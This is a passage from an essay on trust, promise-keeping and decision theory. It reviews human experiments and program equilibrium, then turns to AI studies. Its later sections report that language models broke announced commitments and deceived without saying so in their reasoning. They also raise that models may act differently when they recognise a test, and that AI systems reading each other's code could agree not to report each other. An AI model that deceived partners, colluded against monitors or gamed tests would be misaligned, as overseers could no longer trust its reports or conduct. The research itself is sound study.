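| Two minutes of free talk | 77% | 37 points |

After a silent meeting, people's estimates were no better than guesses. Talk without promises helped somewhat, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.066). Free talk helped much more. The averages imply that people who had talked freely gave cooperators about a 79% chance of cooperating and defectors about 42%. If a driver's chance of stopping matched these estimates, an agent would gain by becoming trustworthy as long as keeping the promise cost less than about 46% of the benefit. After talk without promises, the limit would be about 25%.

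Ten seconds with a silent stranger is a poor test of what a face can reveal, and other studies have found that faces reveal more. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, raters judged whether unfamiliar players would cooperate after three or four seconds, and were right more often than not. They also expected men to cooperate less than women, and young men do cooperate less than young women on television game shows with the same incentives. Some of the raters' accuracy may therefore have come from beliefs about groups. To the extent that drivers distrust a man because he is young and male, he cannot gain their trust by becoming honest.

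A conversation doesn't always help either. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had 105 students talk for ten minutes in groups of three without telling them that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. After the game, the students guessed how the other two had played towards them. They were right 109 times out of 206, and chance alone would have given 108. People who watched the conversations on video did little better. Viewers who didn't yet know about the game did best, with 228 correct guesses out of 409 where chance would have given 210, but only their guesses about the opposite sex were clearly better than chance, a difference Manson and colleagues had not predicted.

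The students seem to have based their predictions on their own choices. In 87% of cases, they expected the other person to make the same choice they did, whether that was to cooperate or defect. After allowing for this, they expected more cooperation from people with higher scores for callousness and manipulation, perhaps because such people can be charming.

This is a problem for the two-chain model, in which an agent's values show in his ordinary conversation and others trust or distrust him accordingly. Ten minutes of small talk didn't reveal enough for that. Manson and colleagues point out that when people know about the game in advance and can discuss it, they are detecting liars as well as defectors. A lie about what someone will do can reveal his plan, but not necessarily the values behind it. But colleagues or flatmates get to know each other over months, not ten minutes, and the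 evidence on people who already know each other is thin. Sparks and colleagues found perfect accuracy among a few acquainted pairs in one study, but accuracy no better than chance in another.

People may also judge trustworthiness less accurately when more money is at stake. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) studied *Golden Balls*, a game show whose finalists talk before each secretly chooses whether to share the jackpot. Contestants cooperated less when the jackpot was larger. Those who laughed or made promises were more likely to cooperate, but the other finalist did not necessarily pick up on these signs. He et al. cite two further studies of game shows in which contestants could talk freely, yet one contestant's choice was unrelated to the other's. In the laboratory experiments in *Mindreading and Manipulation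 in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, people rejected would-be cooperators as partners more often than would-be defectors.

### Reluctant liars

In He and colleagues' experiment, 74 people could talk freely. Sixty-one made some kind of promise to cooperate, and 54 of them kept it. Only three of the other 13 cooperated. A partner who trusted exactly those who promised would have trusted 95% of the cooperators and 41% of the defectors.

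Ten of the 17 defectors gave themselves away by never promising to cooperate, although a promise would have cost them nothing and might have won them more money. Presumably they disliked lying or thought they would do it badly. A causal agent who cared only about money and could control his expression would have promised. The measured accuracy therefore probably overstates how well people would detect him. That figure may be more relevant to Parfit's traveller, who can't lie convincingly.

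When everyone promises, a promise doesn't separate honest people from dishonest ones. Frank and colleagues let some groups of players make promises, and in the several groups they taped, every player promised to cooperate. Across all the groups allowed to make promises, players still defected in more than a quarter of their choices.

### Checking the price first

Suppose you ask a friend for a favour, and before agreeing he asks how long it will take. Even if he helps, you learn that he might have refused if the answer had been different. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, model this with an envelope that shows how much the first player would give up by cooperating in the current round. The amount is usually small but occasionally large. The first player decides whether to open the envelope, and then whether to cooperate. The second player sees both decisions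 and either continues the relationship or ends it.

Let *a* be what the first player gets from a round of cooperation, and *w* the chance of another round. Defecting gets him *c*₁ when the temptation is small, which happens with probability *m*, and *c*₂ when it is large. Both are more than *a*. Suppose the second player leaves as soon as the first player looks or defects.

- If he never looks and always cooperates, he can expect a/(1 − w).
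- If he looks, she will leave whatever he does next, so he may as well defect. He can then expect mc₁ + (1 − m)c₂, which is also what he would get by defecting without looking.

He therefore does best to cooperate without looking if

a/(1 − w) ≥ mc₁ + (1 − m)c₂

The second player also needs a reason to leave someone who looks. If c₁ < a/(1 − w) < c₂, a player who always looks will cooperate when the temptation is small and defect when it is large. The second player does better by leaving him if her average loss from his defections is greater than her average gain from his cooperation.

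For example, a woman lends a traveller her car every month for a fee. Honest dealing is worth 90 a month to him, and w is 0.8, so the arrangement is worth 450. In nine months out of ten, he could get 100 by cheating her out of the fee. In the tenth, a buyer offers him 1,000 for the car. His average temptation is 190, which is less than 450, so he does best if he never asks what the car would sell for. If he always asked, he would sell it when the buyer appeared. She gains 6 in an honest month and would lose 100 if he sold the car, so lending to a man who always asks would bring her an average of 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 100 = −4.6 a month. She is therefore right to stop lending to him if he asks about prices.

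*Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) shows that not looking can also win trust in a one-shot encounter. This works only if the first player is rarely tempted and giving in to temptation would do the other player great harm. If the first player doesn't look, he has to choose based on the average case, in which cooperating is better for him. This can't help the hitchhiker, who knows without looking that he will be 10 better off if he doesn't pay.

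In both models, the first player can be an ordinary causal agent with selfish values. He avoids looking because looking would cause the other player to leave. His ignorance works as a commitment only while others can see that he hasn't looked.

### Trust in people who don't calculate

Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Martin Nowak and David Rand tested the idea in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (2016). Participants decided whether to help someone at a cost to themselves. In one experiment, they could choose whether to find out the exact cost first. In the other, the experimenters measured how long participants took to decide. Another participant then decided how much money to entrust to each of them.

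People were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. Those who helped this way were trusted more than those who calculated before helping, and they also proved more trustworthy with the money.

This could be a response to values. Let h again be what an agent loses by breaking his word. A man with an h of 1,500 has no reason to calculate whether he would lose 10 or 100 by keeping a promise, since he will keep it either way, but a man with an h of 15 has to calculate. Both men may follow CDT, and an observer who sees one of them calculate learns how much he cares about keeping his word. But she might conclude that the man who calculates reopens every decision, while the other follows a rule of not reconsidering. Jordan and colleagues' participants saw only whether someone had calculated, so their trust fits both explanations.

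In *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016), Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett used dilemmas in which someone could save several people by killing one. Across five studies, participants preferred partners who refused to kill, considered them more moral and trustworthy, and trusted them more in economic games. Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets independently found the same main result in *Trust, Trolleys and Social Dilemmas* (2017).

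A later experiment suggests that people don't object to weighing consequences as such. For *Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders during a Global Health Crisis* (2021), Everett and colleagues asked almost 24,000 people in 22 countries about leaders facing dilemmas in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants had less trust in leaders who would sacrifice some people to save more, but more trust in leaders who would help everyone equally instead of favouring their own citizens. Both kinds of leader were trying to do the most good overall, so the difference in trust is easier to explain by what the leaders seemed willing to do to people, or by how much they seemed to care, than by a general dislike of weighing consequences.

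Observers can also base their trust on a misleading sign. Valerio Capraro and colleagues (2018) found that people who refused to sacrifice one person in such a dilemma were no more trustworthy or altruistic towards strangers than people who accepted the sacrifice, although others expected them to be. A selfish agent could exploit this mistake by saying it would refuse.

An experimenter would have to vary motives and ways of deciding independently to separate their effects on trust. Observers might meet a selfish man who strictly follows a rule of keeping promises, and a kind man who works out the consequences of every promise before he keeps it. Their choice of whom to trust would show whether motives or ways of deciding mattered more to them. None of these experiments made that comparison.

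### Promises that nobody can enforce

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) studied promises in a game where one player decides whether to trust another, who can then cheat and may not be caught. Players who had promised to behave well were more likely to do so. Their explanation was that a promise leads the other player to expect good treatment, and the person who made it would feel guilty about disappointing that expectation. In support, Charness and Dufwenberg found that people who thought others expected more of them behaved better.

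Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, offers another explanation for this correlation. People who intend to keep their promises may assume that others can predict that they will. Their intentions would then shape their beliefs about what others expect, and they might keep their promises simply because they prefer to.

He separated the two explanations by switching partners. Pairs exchanged messages before a random draw decided which of them would divide the money. Some of those chosen then learned that they had a new partner, who might have received a similar promise from someone else. The new partner didn't know about the switch and so expected just as much. People were more likely to be generous when they had made the promise themselves than when someone else had. If they had acted only to avoid disappointing others, they should have treated new partners as well as old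 ones. They were more like the traveller who wants his own promises kept than the one who merely dislikes guilt.

But a changed decision rule could produce the same pattern. Before the draw, both partners would gain from a firm agreement that whoever was chosen would be generous. An agent who does whatever he would have committed to beforehand would honour that agreement after winning the draw, and would owe nothing to a new partner whose deal was with someone else. FDT recommends the same behaviour only if the first partner could predict him well enough. A few written messages are a weak basis for such a prediction, so a preference for keeping promises is the more natural explanation.

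He and colleagues describe another experiment, by Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters, in which a written promise sometimes didn't reach the other player. People tended to keep their promises even when they knew the other player hadn't received them. An undelivered promise could not have led the other player to trust them, so an FDT agent would lack its usual reason to pay. However, people were about as trustworthy in a comparison group whose messages had nothing to do with the game. Ismayilov and Potters concluded that promising doesn't make people trustworthy, but that trustworthy people are more likely to promise.

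He and his colleagues found some evidence that promises change behaviour. They used the choices of people who couldn't make promises to predict how many of those who talked freely would cooperate, comparing people who were equally confident that their partners would cooperate. The prediction was about 62%, but 77% cooperated. Part of that difference could come from a dislike of breaking one's word, or equally from a rule of carrying out agreements. In every group, people also cooperated more the more they expected their partners to. Both Gauthier's constrained maximizers and people with MacIntosh's conditional preferences would do the same.

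These people do not seem to have cared mainly about how much money the other person got. When Frank and colleagues ruled out promises, economics students defected in 72% of their choices and other students in 47%. When they allowed promises, the figures fell to 29% and 26%. A study by He and colleagues used a separate test to sort participants into selfish and social types. The selfish ones cooperated much less than the social ones only when they hadn't met their partners first. Someone can apparently be fairly selfish about money and still keep a promise, so a driver who looked only for signs of generosity would leave behind many passengers who would have paid her.

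## What changes when agents can read each other's code?

A driver who judges a traveller by his face and his talk is often wrong. If the traveller were a computer program and she had its source code, she could in principle work out what it would do at the door. People rarely meet exact copies of themselves or anyone who can predict their behaviour almost perfectly. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that AI systems may meet both, because others can copy or inspect their code.

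In a framework Moshe Tennenholtz set out in 2004, each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the other's source code and returns an act. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

### Submitting a program

In the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs of 100, 90, 0 and −10, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. We will call this program the matcher. The table gives the payoff to the player who submits the program on the left.

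| | Other submits the matcher | Other always defects | Other always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matcher** | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| **Always defects** | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **Always cooperates** | −10 | −10 | 90 |

If both players submit the matcher, both get 90. A player who switched to a program that always defects would get 0, because the two programs' texts would differ and the matcher would defect. Two matchers are therefore a program equilibrium. So are two programs that always defect, since nobody can get more than 0 against such a program.

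DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a causal agent can use a program like this without adopting another decision theory. The other program has not yet read the agent's program when the agent chooses what to submit, so that choice causes what the other program does. If the other player submits the matcher with probability m, submitting the matcher is worth 90m more to the agent than submitting a program that always defects. The matcher also does at least as well as that program against each program in the table. Even a selfish causal agent therefore submits the matcher, which only has to compare two texts.

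This works because once the other program has read his, he can't step in and defect himself. The program is a commitment, like the watch a traveller might leave with the driver. He must also submit it before the other side reads anything, or he is in the same position as with Monday's driver.

### Matching, proving and simulating

The matcher is fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code, which doesn't change what the program does, the two texts differ and both programs defect, as Andrew Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Two strangers who thought of the matcher independently would almost certainly write it differently and get 0 each.

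Mihály Bárász and colleagues relaxed the requirement in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No program can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements. Its behavior against a copy of itself is less obvious, since each copy's choice seems to depend on the other's. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains the solution using Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

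1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so P is true.
3. The system can prove step 2 from FairBot's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

A real program can't search forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that considers only proofs up to some length k. Critch and two colleagues had shown that two copies of this version cooperate if k is large enough. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which the matcher would exploit.

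However, proof-based programs do not always cooperate with each other. Suppose one program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and a second defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when the two meet, the first cooperates and the second defects, whatever the value of k. They must act in opposite ways because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other. No opponent can exploit the second program, so it must be the one that defects.

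A program may also be cooperative even though the other program can't prove it. If the first program cooperates only because a search it runs fails, the other must prove that the search fails, and that proof may be longer than any it can look for. Whether short enough proofs exist is an open problem in logic.

The other approach is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. If both programs do this, each runs the other running itself, and neither finishes. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Oesterheld avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies what it does. If ε is 0.05, a chain of such programs running one another ends after about 20 runs on average. The last one cooperates, and the others copy it. A program that always defects would get 0.05 × 100 = 5 on average against this program, while a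 copy of this program would get 90.

### Paying to simulate

Running someone else's program takes time and computing power. Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other before choosing. They show that if the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated, simulation allows equilibria that are better for both players.

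The hitchhiker case shows how the cost of simulation matters. Suppose the traveller is a program that pays with probability x, and the driver can pay c to simulate it and learn what it will do, including the result of any random choice. The calculation is the same as when the driver could inspect the traveller's character, so she does equally well with or without simulating when x = 1 − c/4.

| Cost of simulating (c) | Chance that the traveller pays | Driver's expected gain |
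|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.5% | 5.75 |
| 1 | 75% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| More than 2.4 | No deal | 0 |

In the earlier case the percentages were shares of honest travellers, whereas here a single traveller chooses how often to pay. He doesn't pay every time, because then she would have no reason to simulate him and he could cheat safely. She still simulates him 10% of the time at any cost below 2.4, so lowering the cost makes him more reliable without making her simulate him more often.

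He gets 90 on average whenever there is a deal, so any further fall in the cost benefits only the driver. Kovařík and his colleagues also describe games in which the option to simulate leaves both players worse off.

### What the other side has to check

A driver who has the traveller's code can check whether the program pays once it is home and owes her 10, without considering its values or its decision theory. But she can't learn from this check whether the program will keep other promises, or what it will do if the trip goes in a way the check didn't cover.

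A decision procedure covers many more situations, but she can't predict an agent's behavior from its procedure alone. A selfish FDT agent pays only if it believes that her decision depended on the output of its procedure. So she would also have to check its values and its beliefs about her, and might have to work out what it expects her to conclude.

If she checks the agent's values, she has to find a concern for keeping promises and make sure it outweighs the fare and any likely bribe. She also has to know that the agent acts on its values and won't lose them on the way home. In return, she learns something about how it would behave in deals nobody has thought of yet.

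Two writers on artificial intelligence expected agents to change their values for this sort of reason. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an artificial agent would normally protect its utility function from change, with some exceptions. For example, it might add a desire to take revenge even when doing so would set back its other goals, and reveal this to an opponent, who would then be less likely to attack.

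Nick Bostrom applied the idea to promises in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent might miss good deals because others couldn't trust it to do its part, so it might adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it had. This is MacIntosh's solution with verification added. Omohundro and Bostrom both argued about what such an agent would have reason to do, and neither had a method for verifying its goals. The new goal is unnecessary for a single deal if the partner can check conduct directly, but it becomes useful when the parties can't write down in advance everything they want from each other.

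Any check fails if the agent can change its conduct without changing what the other side sees. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this for programs that may receive only partial information about their opponents. If each player can always substitute a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. For example, a partner who tests a program on sample cases can deter cheating only if the program can't tell a test from a real interaction.

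Duclaux and colleagues generally found more cooperation when agents had more information. They calculated how eight programs would fare against one another if each could read the other's full code, and then simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. They see this as partly a danger, because people may use AI systems to check on other AI systems, and two systems that can read each other's code may be able to agree not to report each other.

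### Which properties an agent would keep

A partner who has verified an agent also needs to know whether the agent will rewrite itself later. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. The two can be the same agent at different times. The paper says that properties "tile" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them later.

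CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. Demski and his colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, regard this as a kind of inconsistency in the theory.

They prove that updateless decision theory passes under certain assumptions. An updateless agent chooses what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. In one version, it chooses a complete policy, meaning a response to every possible observation. The proof for this version is short:

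1. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that leads to the same outward behaviour without it.
2. Assume that the value of a policy depends only on this behaviour.
3. The two policies are then equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers one that modifies itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self. They want a result for agents that can't foresee exactly what they will decide. Their second version therefore chooses one response at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose that on two occasions it must press either a red or a green button, and it gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red now and ends up with $5.

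The theorem for the second version has to assume that such problems don't arise. It also assumes that each self-modification changes only one response, and that the agent can judge how good its future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and his colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call their results mathematical sketches.

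In the hitchhiker case, the assumption in step 2 rules out a driver who responds to the traveller's values instead of his conduct, so the theorem doesn't show that a selfish updateless agent would keep its values if it met such a driver. The theorems also concern whether an agent is content with its future choices by its own standards. A thoroughly selfish agent could be content in this sense and still cheat anyone whose decision didn't depend on its policy.

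### Programs that language models read and write

Language models can read and write code, so researchers have begun to test them in these games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

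If it were equally likely to misjudge cooperative programs and other programs, it would trust 88% of the cooperative ones and 12% of the others. By the earlier formula, an agent would then gain from becoming trustworthy as long as the loss from keeping the promise was less than about 86% of the benefit. The limit was about 46% for people who had talked freely. But the strategies came from a research library, so the people who wrote them had no reason to mislead a reader.

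In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other, and revised them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some players to maximize their payoffs, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents.

The researchers then used the payoffs to model which types would spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest players and a population of deceivers were both stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximizers displaced the other two types. The programs relied on the opponent's code mainly in the first round, and the players then adapted to what had already happened, so some of the cooperation probably came from repeated play rather than transparency.

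In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaced code with plain English. One player, the dictator, reads the other's written strategy and either splits a sum of money equally or takes it all. Glass used Claude Opus 4.6 to determine what each of nine strategies implied about each of the others. Two other models matched at least 96% of its answers.

The most successful strategy was to share with anyone who would share in return. Always taking came last, and always sharing came second to last. One strategy punished anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. So if others can read an agent's strategy and object to it, the agent can lose by being honest only with people who would otherwise refuse to deal with it.

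Glass concludes that such games reward functional rather than causal decision theory, since a causal agent deciding each case separately would always take. But the agent is choosing which strategy to submit, and that choice affects how others respond when they read the strategy. A causal agent therefore has the same reason to submit a conditional strategy as to submit the matcher. Glass's conclusion applies only to an agent that has to make a new decision after others have read its code.

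In the experiment, the judging model also carries out every strategy as written, so no agent can publish one strategy and follow another. The results show what an agent might gain if others could read its strategy and rely on it, but not whether they could.

### Promises by language models

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do what they announce. They put nine models into six one-shot games, told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, and let it choose privately. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with two possible acts, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by departing from them.

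The researchers assigned the announcements, and nothing bound the models to them. Some departures also harmed nobody, as when a player stays away from a bar that would otherwise be overcrowded. The 56.6% is therefore not the rate at which these models would break their own promises, but it does show that a model's announcement is a poor guide to what it will do.

In another experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three models write their own private plans, make a public announcement and then act, over ten rounds of each game. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the departures from the announcement were already in the private plan. A partner who had read the plans would have foreseen most of these departures. But a model might write a different plan if it knew that its partner would read it.

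Reading a model's reasoning did not always reveal that it was about to break its word. Shi and colleagues found that in most cases where a model broke a promise in the one-shot games, it did not say that it knew it was doing so.

The same model could be perfectly honest in one repeated game and depart from nearly every announcement in another, so a partner who had watched it keep its word in one game would have learned little about how it would act in the next. Some models treated announcements as binding, which put them at a disadvantage from the start against models that did not. Neither experiment shows whether the models broke their word because of their values or their way of deciding.

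### Can anyone read a current model?

Someone who has a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to input, can run an exact copy of it. This allows a kind of simulation, but the model's behavior also depends on its instructions, on anything else it has read, and often on chance, so another agent would need all of these to know what it will do. For many models, other agents can send queries but cannot get the weights, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it.

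Proof is much further off. Glass considers it hopeless in practice to prove what a general program written by an adversary will do. A language model's weights contain no line specifying its utility function or decision theory, so a partner can't look up whether it values keeping promises. In Gauthier's terms, current models are at best translucent, but the proofs of cooperation require transparency.

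A model can still make its promise readable by handing the deal to a short program. If the program holds the fare and releases it when the driver brings the traveller home, she needs to read only the program, whatever the model's values or decision theory. This works for promises that a short program can state and carry out, but a promise to look after someone's interests while they are away would still require trust in the model.
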